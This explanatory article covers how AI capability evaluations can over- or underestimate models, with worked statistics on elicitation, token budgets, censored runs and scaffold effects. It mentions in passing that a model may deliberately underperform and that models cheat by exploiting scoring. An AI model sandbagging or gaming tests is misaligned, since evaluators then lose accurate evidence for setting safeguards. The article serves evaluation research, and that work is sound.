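# Directional bias in AI capability estimates, and whether evaluation reports should correct for it

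## What a capability evaluation estimates, and how an estimate can lean one way

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as find a flaw in a program, answer an expert's questions, or carry out a day of software work without help. Developers run these tests before they release a model, as do government bodies and independent research groups. Many developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models have committed to basing their safeguards on the results. A result that is too low can therefore leave a dangerous model under weak safeguards, and one that is too high can hold back a harmless model or make progress look faster than it is.

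Many researchers think capability evaluations mostly underestimate models, because a model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with its abilities. Cheating, leaked test questions and tasks that are tidier than real work inflate scores. Researchers disagree about which errors are larger overall and whether evaluators should correct their published figures.

Capability here means what a model can do with a stated set of tools, computing budget and method. Its performance in one test is evidence of that capability, but sometimes poor evidence.

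### How a test runs

An evaluator starts with a set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. Tasks longer than a single question also need a scaffold (or harness), the software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it step by step. A token budget limits how much text, measured in word fragments called tokens, the model may read and write in one attempt. These conditions, together with the prompt, the number of attempts and any feedback, make up the protocol. In the AXRP interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes, of the Berkeley research non-profit METR, which tests frontier models, said that a benchmark is usually just a data set, while a protocol also includes clearing away spurious failures on a practice set of tasks before running the real one.

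Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers prompts that encourage a model to split a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, and setups in which copies of the model criticise one another. AISI compares the gains from such techniques to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator obtained and the score the same model would get with better elicitation.

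METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one such routine. Staff choose a scaffold and fix obvious faults on a small "dev set" of tasks. They launch six independent runs on every task in a separate, larger "test set", about 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards they check whether the model cheated and whether its token budget was large enough.

METR's headline result is the time horizon, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced: the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Human professionals attempt each task against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. (Where no usable human time exists, an expert estimates one.) The model attempts the same tasks. The evaluator then fits a curve to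 its results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), and Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

This procedure produces an estimate, which is distinct from the target quantity, the thing being estimated. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the target without reference to any fitted curve. For each task length, they consider the model's average chance of success across all tasks of the relevant kind and that length. The 50% horizon is the length at which this chance falls to one half. METR's 228 tasks and its choice of curve are only a means of estimating that length. The estimate depends on the choice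 of curve. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lower the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

### Random error and directional bias

If an evaluator runs the same test twice, the scores will differ, because a model's output varies from run to run. They will differ more if the evaluator also draws new tasks. This is random error, and repetition reduces it. If a model succeeds half the time, its measured pass rate over 100 independent attempts has a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the true value) of five percentage points. Over 10,000 attempts, the standard error falls to half a point.

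According to METR, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Adding new tasks would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the estimate much more than rerunning the same ones, which would help little.

METR calculates the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It randomly resamples task families, tasks and attempts from its own data thousands of times and recomputes the horizon each time. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) estimates a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

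Directional bias is error that on average falls on one side of the true value and does not shrink when the evaluator repeats the same test. It equals E[estimate] − true value, where E is the average over many repetitions. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, reports an extreme case. The test SecEval allowed each answer five tokens, but the service providing access to the model GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests returned error messages. The scoring program searched those messages for the letters A to D, found a few, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the same model scored 81.4%. Adding thousands of questions at the five-token limit would have made the 0.3% look more certain without correcting the error.

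Random noise in an input can also bias the result in one direction. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The largest values in a noisy set are usually overestimates, so the longest tasks on METR's list are probably shorter than labeled, and the time horizons of the strongest models are probably too long. This is an upward bias, although the field worries mostly about underestimates. One correction would cut those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%.

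### Why a success proves more than a failure

Evaluations may underestimate capability because a success shows that a model can do a task under the given conditions, but a failure doesn't necessarily show that it can't. The model may lack the ability, the prompt may have cut off the instructions, or the attempt may have stopped at a budget limit. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement (2026)*, which defines capability as a stable pattern across many similar test items, calls a single failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

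In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) turned the point into a procedure. Evaluators read the transcripts and sort failures by how easily they could fix them:

- Spurious failures have an easy, general remedy. The model refuses on ethical grounds, for instance, or submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left.
- Real failures have no obvious remedy, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
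- Tradeoffs have a remedy that may do harm on other tasks. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that checks less will make more mistakes.

On the final test, evaluators fix spurious failures or count those runs as successes, and they leave real failures uncorrected. They are not allowed to lower the total score by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat, so the procedure adjusts scores upward by design. METR called the scheme "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not confirmed by experiment that failures divide into spurious and real ones.

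Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state the general argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A success "conclusively establishes" a capability, so evaluations provide a lower bound, but they provide no upper bound because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a type of memory error) in one benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% with one attempt at each flaw and 100% with several.

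Barnett and Thiergart state that their lower bound assumes the test tasks are a good proxy for the real ones. A 60% score on a standard question set predicts a similar score on further questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from it. The lower bound also requires the model's successes to be genuine. When METR (2026) revised its task suite, it changed or removed tasks that a model could easily pass by exploiting the scoring, which produce false successes. It also changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, which can produce false failures.

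Failures can carry information about whether a model has an ability, but how much depends on whether they have separate causes. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it, and that a model with the ability would show it half the time under any one method. After five failures under five unrelated methods, the probability that the model has the ability drops from 50% to about 3%. If one faulty setting blocked all five attempts, the probability stays at 50%.

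Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put the lower-bound idea into a mathematical model. They place danger on a single scale and order the tests along it by severity. The estimate ŷ is the highest level at which any test detects danger. Tests above the model's true level y always fail, and a function r gives the rate of detection at each level below. The probability that the estimate lands at or below some level x is then

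F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y.

If the detection rate k is constant and the true level is well above zero, the estimate falls short of the truth by about 1/k on average. The shortfall is half a level at a rate of 2 and two levels at a rate of 0.5. Thin testing near the top of the scale makes it much more likely that an evaluation will miss a crossing of the danger threshold. In the weaker of two simulated scenarios on a ten-level scale, with the threshold at level five, the chance of a miss was just under 10%, but it rose to 40% when the detection rate dropped to 0.1 above level six.

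The bias in this model, E[ŷ] − y, is negative, although the paper's text calls it positive. Bova and colleagues assume there are no false positives to keep the mathematics tractable, as they acknowledge in a footnote, so the estimate can miss danger but cannot overstate it. The model is useful for seeing how the size of a shortfall depends on the density of tests, but it is not evidence that estimates from real evaluations tend to be too low.

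### The best of several methods

A small calculation shows why limited effort alone produces a shortfall. Suppose that the possible ways of eliciting a model have true scores spread evenly between 20% and 60%. An evaluator tries n of them at random and reports the best. The expected result is

20 + 40 × n/(n + 1).

One method scores 40% on average, the best of three scores 50%, and the best of 20 scores about 58%. With n methods, the expected gap between the best score and the 60% maximum is 40/(n + 1) percentage points, which is ten points for three methods and about two for 20. Repeating the same three methods doesn't reduce the expected ten-point gap.

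The direction of the bias depends on why the measured scores differ. If every method instead had a true score of 40%, and noise alone scattered the measured scores evenly between 20% and 60%, the best of three would still average 50%, but that would now be ten points too high. The best of 20 would average 18 points too high. In real evaluations, scores differ both because of noise and because some methods are better than others. Scoring the chosen method again on tasks that played no part in the choice removes the bias from picking a lucky score, which is a good reason to keep a dev set apart from a test set.

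### One score, several targets

Whether 50% is too low depends on what the evaluator wanted to know. One target is performance under this protocol, which is enough for comparing two models on equal terms. Another is performance in ordinary use. A third is the performance a well-funded team could reach. In 2024, METR aimed for something close to this, the performance that plausible further enhancement of the model would make accessible.

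The word "capability" is itself used for more than one of these. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines it in terms of average performance over a range of questions and prompts. By that definition, the 40% average in the calculation above is the right figure, and the best of three overstates capability.

Evaluations are often meant to have more than one target. The European Union's AI Code of Practice, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), calls for elicitation that matches both potential misusers and the model's expected use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues similarly treat results at large computing budgets as informative about well-resourced actors, and results at small budgets as informative about everyone else. Misusers also vary in how well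 they can elicit capabilities, and Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably do better than amateurs but might not match a state.

The errors fit into one identity:

score − target = inflation − elicitation gap + task difference

Let A be the model's genuine performance on the test tasks under the evaluator's protocol, B its performance on the same tasks with the elicitation that the target assumes, and T its performance on the target tasks with that elicitation. Then score − T = (score − A) − (B − A) + (B − T). The first bracket is inflation, the second is the elicitation gap, and the third is the task difference, meaning how much easier the test tasks are than the target tasks. Random error adds to these terms but averages out.

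The table applies the identity to invented numbers that continue the earlier calculation. The evaluator tried three methods, so genuine performance is 50%, and two points of inflation make the score 52%. An ordinary user tries one method and a well-funded team tries 20. Performance on real work is ten points lower than on the test for the user and three points lower for the team.

| Target | Inflation | Elicitation gap | Task difference | Target value | Score minus target |
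|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This protocol, test tasks | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% | +2 |
| Ordinary use | 2 | −10 | 10 | 30% | +22 |
| Well-funded team | 2 | 8 | 3 | 55% | −3 |

The same 52% score is 22 points too high as an estimate of what the ordinary user would achieve and three points too low for the well-funded team. The elicitation gap is negative for the ordinary user, who puts in less effort than the evaluator did. For the team the gap is eight points, but inflation and easy tasks raise the score by five, which offsets most of it. An evaluator who knew only about the gap and added eight points to the score would report 60%, five points above the team's true figure.

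## Computing budgets that stop a model before it succeeds

A token budget can make a test understate a model's ability even when the prompt, tools and scoring all work. Suppose a model needs 12 million tokens to find a flaw in a program, but the evaluator allows 10 million. The scaffold ends the run at the limit, and the scoring program finds no answer and records a zero, the same score it would give a model that could never find the flaw.

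AISI's July 2026 post *More compute, more capability* reports results on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

### What larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect on seven benchmarks with up to 12 models. In the main experiment, they ran six models on five benchmarks: FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam or HLE (expert questions from many subjects), TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) and HealthBench (medical conversations that a language model grades against doctors' criteria). The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They added AISI's earlier results for five models on The Last Ones and for ten models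 on 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a small system to find a hidden string. The newest model was from April 2026.

Each run in the main experiment had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, and the cybersecurity tests allowed up to 100 million. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued, a process called context compaction. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a second language model ended the run if three or more in a row meant the same thing.

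Except in the cybersecurity tests, each model attempted every task ten times. In five runs it learned whether each answer was right, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. In the other five it saw only an acknowledgment of each answer. The cybersecurity tests had five runs per task, all with feedback on correctness. A run counts as a success from its first correct answer, so one long run also gives a score for every smaller budget.

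The table shows how much the average score rose between the budget that published tests typically use and the largest budget in the experiment. The last column is that gain divided by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points, with spread | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
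| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The spreads on FrontierMath and HLE are nearly as large as the average gains, so some models gained far more than others. The FrontierMath result also rests on only 12 tasks, so its 11.7-point gain amounts to between one and two tasks. TerminalBench gained 1.3 points, but its budget rose by only 37%. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget would be almost as large as FrontierMath's, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond the 37% increase.

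These gains are accurate only if a model works the same way whatever its budget. In a July note on measures of model ability, METR (2026) points out that an agent expecting to work for a week may choose a different strategy from one expecting to work for a day. A model may therefore achieve less in the first million tokens of a 10-million-token run than it would if it knew it had only one million, which would make the gain from a larger budget look too big. It is unclear how large this effect is in practice.

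### Why AISI also reports a gain of 25%

In its July post, AISI reports a much larger gain for software. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The two results are compatible because the gains in the table are measured from the upper end of the typical range (7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro), and most of the improvement happens before that point.

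The 25% is probably a relative increase. AISI also reports a 22% increase for mathematics and academic questions, but neither FrontierMath nor HLE scores rose by more than 12 percentage points in total as the budget increased beyond each benchmark's typical budget. The two software benchmarks ended at around 66% on average, so a 25% relative increase would be about 13 percentage points.

Which starting point is fairer depends on the limits evaluators actually use, which are hard to establish. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources and found no token limit in 42 of them. For the software benchmarks, they had to use their own runs to convert time and turn limits into tokens. The 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench correspond to its longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median task has a limit of 15 minutes. On most tasks, a standard run probably stops much closer to 1 million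 tokens, so the larger gain is the relevant one there.

### Whether the score was still rising

A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is only a minimum. To check for this, McFadyen and colleagues calculated the slope of each curve at the cap:

slope at the cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the score at a given budget. On a log scale, doubling the budget is about 0.301 (log₁₀ 2) of a tenfold increase, so dividing the change in score by 0.301 gives the slope in percentage points per tenfold increase. If a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 63% at 10 million, the slope is 3/0.301, or about ten points. The researchers counted a slope below one point as a plateau.

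By this measure, all six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, and all ten tested on the capture-the-flag puzzles were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, HLE and SWE-Bench Pro. Two models levelled off on The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had reached the limit of its ability, and the much stronger Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the attack.

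One point per tenfold increase is a low threshold, equivalent to 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget. On a benchmark of 100 tasks with five runs each, two successes during that doubling are enough to meet it, and on FrontierMath's 12 tasks one is enough. A "still rising" result for a single model may therefore be luck, but the same result for all ten models on the capture-the-flag puzzles is much harder to dismiss.

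A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit, because something other than the budget may have stopped the runs. In the runs with feedback, the token budget ended 39% of the failed attempts on TerminalBench, but only 14% on FrontierMath, 8% on HLE and 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. The rest ended because the model kept repeating an answer. More tokens alone would not have helped those runs, though a fresh start or a different scaffold might have.

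Plateaus also matter for how evaluators report results, as METR explains in its July note. If scores level off at a modest budget, one score at that budget is enough, but there is no plateau score to report if they never level off. An evaluator could instead report the budget a model needs to reach a fixed score, but no finite budget is enough for a model that never reaches it.

### Failures as censored runs

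Let T be the number of tokens a model needs to succeed at a task and C the limit. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats the result of a run as min(T, C), the smaller of the two. If the model succeeds, the evaluator knows T. If the limit stops the run first, the run is censored, and the evaluator knows only that T is larger than C. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they developed survival analysis to deal with it. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) already uses one of the standard tools of survival analysis, the Kaplan–Meier curve, with an agent's decision to end an episode as the event and 20 steps as the limit.

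An invented example shows what the method can do. A model attempts 100 tasks once each, with a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt. It solves 40 within the first million. A server fault then stops 15 of the 60 unfinished runs. Of the 45 runs that continue, 15 solve their task before the limit and 30 reach it without a solution. The plain score is 55%.

The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the chances of remaining unsolved in each stretch, counting only the runs that were still going:

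60/100 × 30/45 = 0.40

It therefore estimates that the model would have solved 60% of the tasks within 10 million tokens. The extra five points come from assuming that the 15 interrupted runs would have succeeded as often as the 45 that continued, a third of which did. This assumption is reasonable when a server fault stops the runs, but not when a rule stops them because they look stuck, as the rule against repeated answers does. The right figure could be anywhere from 55%, if none of the 15 runs would have succeeded, to 70%, if all of them would have.

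Above 10 million tokens the method has nothing to offer. Let s be the share of tasks the model could solve with unlimited tokens, and F(t) the share of those solvable tasks that it solves within t tokens. The score at budget t is then

y(t) = s × F(t)

The test measures only the product, and only up to the limit. Very different values of s fit the example equally well:

| Tasks the model could ever solve | Share of those it solves within 10 million tokens | Score at 10 million tokens | Highest score at any budget |
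|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

In the first row, the model can never solve any of the tasks it still fails, while in the last row it would solve all of them with more budget. For any s between 60% and 100%, setting F(t) = y(t)/s reproduces the whole measured curve exactly, so no analysis of these runs can distinguish the cases.

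Raising the token limit can show that more tasks are solvable, but it gives only weaker evidence that the rest are not. If the model reached 90% at 100 million tokens, at least 90% of the tasks would be solvable. If it stayed at 60%, it would be more plausible that the model could never solve the remaining tasks, but some might still need 200 million tokens.

An evaluator can also estimate s by assuming a shape for the curve. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post on joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. That pattern cannot continue past 100%, and the rising part of the curve doesn't show where it will flatten, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape as much as on the runs.

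### Longer tasks and newer models

Budget limits do not affect all tasks equally. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 capture-the-flag puzzles and compared the time each takes a skilled human with the fewest tokens that any model needed to solve it. Tokens rose roughly as a power of human time:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a

The fitted exponent a was about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs between five and ten times as many tokens. Estimates from other kinds of task fall on both sides of this range. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found an exponent of 0.644 for GPT-5.4 on puzzles that combine mathematics and programming, or about 4.4 times the tokens. *Think Fast* (2026) compared models' time horizons with a similar horizon measured in reasoning tokens, and found that ten times the human time goes with roughly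 15 times the tokens.

The two lower estimates may be too low because budgets that stop a model early can also keep tasks out of the data. AISI's fit includes only tasks that some model solved, and the Project Euler fit includes only problems that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time. The missing tasks probably include many that need the most tokens. AISI's own round figures rise more steeply than its exponents imply: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task.

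A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's time horizon. On its capture-the-flag puzzles, AISI estimated the 80% time horizon of the best current models at roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget raised the estimate for one recent model from around 40 minutes to around four hours.

Both are increases of six or seven times, with a budget 20 times larger. If the budget had been the only obstacle, an exponent of 1.0 or less would predict an increase of at least 20 times, so the models must also have been failing long tasks for other reasons. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because, according to another AISI post quoted by METR, success rates without the 2.5-million cap were too high to calculate a horizon at all. This happens when a test has too few hard tasks.

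Newer models often gain more from a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement between generations into three parts. Newer models could solve more of the tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. They also solved those tasks more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench, but used fewer tokens on only four. The gain at large budgets therefore comes mainly from solving harder tasks, and less from using fewer tokens.

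The pattern doesn't hold on every benchmark. The researchers measured how steeply each model's score climbs once the model starts solving tasks, and compared this with release dates. The rank correlation, which is 1 if every newer model's score climbs more steeply than every older one's, was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag puzzles, 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and 0.2 or less on the other three benchmarks. Every figure except the 0.94 comes from only six models.

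Where the pattern holds, a fixed budget understates new models more than old ones and makes progress look slower than it is. AISI found that, for models from the past year, the trend in cybersecurity time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months.

### Budget tests by other groups

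More recent tests also show gains from larger budgets, including with newer models. FrontierML, which Induction Labs published in October 2026, gives agents 21 long tasks, a 12-hour computing session and $10, $50 or $200 to spend. According to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4, 52.4 and 58.8 at the three budgets. Both gains work out to about ten points per tenfold increase in budget, with no sign of levelling off. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a weaker model on this test, rose only from 25.5 at $10 to 29.6 at $200. The money pays for computing power and data, and in 28% of runs the agents trained a model or part of one, so the gains don't come only from longer runs.

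In the three-hour runs in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a solve in the third hour cost about eight times as much as one in the first. The first hour produced 58% of the solves and each of the next two produced 21%, while the share of spending rose from 18% to 31% to 51%. Spending rose because each step sends the model the whole history again, and that history keeps growing. Running the full benchmark with GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $30,581, which helps explain why evaluators set limits.

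In the March post, AISI and Irregular suggest choosing the budget at which the cost per success (total spending divided by the number of successes) is lowest. In the hourly figures above, that point comes at the end of the first hour or earlier, and an evaluator who stopped there would miss 42% of the solves. This rule is better for getting cheap results than for finding out what a model can do. On AISI's puzzles, about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and the average run at the higher limit cost around $10.

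A small budget can also reverse the ranking of two methods. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) tested a new way of organising long automated research projects. On each of four software tasks, the new method did worse than its strongest rival at a quarter of the token budget and better at the full budget.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents on open-ended tasks improve quickly at first and then more slowly, until fresh attempts would be a better use of the tokens. A plateau in one long run may therefore not be the limit of what the model can do.

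Token budgets from different studies are hard to compare directly because studies count tokens differently. McFadyen and colleagues counted all of a model's input, output and reasoning tokens equally. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which set a limit of 5 million, counted each output token as two input tokens and discounted repeated input by 90%.

### Gains that depend on feedback

Some of the gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured depend on telling the model whether its answer is right. On HLE, the larger token budget added 15.5 ± 12.3 points with feedback and 8.3 ± 7.5 without. With feedback, further submissions raised the HLE score by 25.2 points over the first answer, compared with 9.3 points without. Feedback made less difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gain was 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect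 on whether a run eventually succeeded.

Letting a model resubmit its answer can raise its score more than giving it more tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the typical budget added 0.3 points, while resubmission added an average of 14.4 across the two conditions. The corresponding average gains were 17.3 points on HLE, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath.

Users who can't check a model's answers can't give it such feedback, so they may get worse results than these. Even the runs without feedback may overstate how well models do in ordinary use, because a run counts as a success if any of its answers is correct, even one the model later abandons. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer of each run, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse.

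Splitting the token budget of one long run among ten shorter ones raised the average HLE score from 41.7% to 60.6% and the HealthBench score from 50.1% to 78.4%, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. A user would still have to pick out the successful attempt. Newer models gained less from the split, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

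Software and hacking tasks often provide feedback, because people can see whether a program passes its tests or an attack gets into the system. A well-funded attacker could therefore expect gains closer to those AISI measured with feedback on its cybersecurity tests. For someone with an HLE-style question and no way to check the answer, the 8.3-point gain is a better estimate, though probably still too high.

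## Methods the evaluator did not try, and effort the model withheld

A model with plenty of tokens can still score below its ability. The evaluator also chooses the prompt, scaffold and tools, whether to train the model further, and how to score refusals. Each of these choices can create an elicitation gap, and so can a model that deliberately underperforms.

Changing the prompt can raise a model's score by more than ten points or barely affect it. In *Humains-Junior* (2025), one standard prompt raised GPT-4o's factual accuracy from 73.5% to 85.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 88.3% to 93.3%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed, going from 74.3% to 74.0%. The test had only 100 questions, so a five-point change could easily be noise, and all these models are now old. Prompts can also lower scores. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, cites an experiment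 that measured the parts of a scaffold separately. Long-term memory added 5.6 points and tools added 3.3, while the system prompt (the standing instructions) lowered the score by 2.3.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The scoring compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives the same model two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

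Each game takes many separate requests to Astra, and the two harnesses differ in what they carry over between requests. The Standard harness keeps only the notes Astra writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning, and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
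|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, max and high. At equal effort, changing the harness changed the score by 36 to 80 points. The Provider Adapter was also 34% to 60% cheaper at every level, so the gain can't have come from a bigger computing budget.

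ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare across models because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. That interface supplies all the information needed to solve a game and lets the model decide what to keep in its notes. ARC Prize also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

The Standard score of 62.7% therefore estimates how Astra performs with the interface its competitors also get. The 99.9% score estimates how it performs with the memory features OpenAI designed for it, which is closer to what a paying customer would have. The Standard score has an elicitation gap, of 37 points, only if the target is performance with those features rather than with the common interface.

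Comparing scores from different harnesses makes progress look faster than it was. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so 37 points of the apparent 92-point jump came from the change of harness.

Sol had also gained from better memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to reinterpret the game every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI sells the service that provides the two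 settings and benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a common interface that removes it may reduce their performance more than that of a model trained differently. Testing every model in the same harness therefore may not produce the same elicitation gap for each.

### How much scaffolds usually matter

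On software tasks, METR found no such gap. In a February note, METR (2026) compared its own general scaffolds with two commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code gave Claude Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than METR's scaffold did in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex did the same for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively and check on the work, whereas its tests run without human input.

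In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, using three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. They also reran the same scaffold as a control, which most comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. They also ran four of the models on a set of 445 tasks and could rule out a difference of more than five points between scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons.

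There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two scaffolds. The lower scores coincided with answers being cut off at an output limit, and OpenCode doesn't continue truncated answers. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

Other studies report larger differences. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) looked at models listed on the SWE-bench leaderboard with more than one scaffold and found a median spread of 15.6 points between a model's best and worst scores. Repeat submissions of the same scaffold and model differed by a median of 5.4 points, so ordinary variation accounts for some of the spread but probably not all of it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude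 Code.

One explanation is that the choice of scaffold matters most when one scaffold lacks something the model needs, such as access to its earlier reasoning or a way to finish a long answer. At least on coding tasks, scores from scaffolds without such a fault often differ no more than scores from two runs of the same scaffold.

The results in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) fit this less well. GAIA's questions require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace compared a simple loop with two scaffolds that have a separate planning step. On the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only six for GPT-5.5. The simple loop used a different web tool from the other two, which may account for part of the gap. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the planning step may have partly substituted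 for it.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the data did not support this. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that, across seven scaffolds, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds on a lenient measure of success (a rank correlation of −0.73), but not on the share of tasks with full marks (+0.16). Evaluators therefore can't assume that differences between scaffolds will shrink as models improve.

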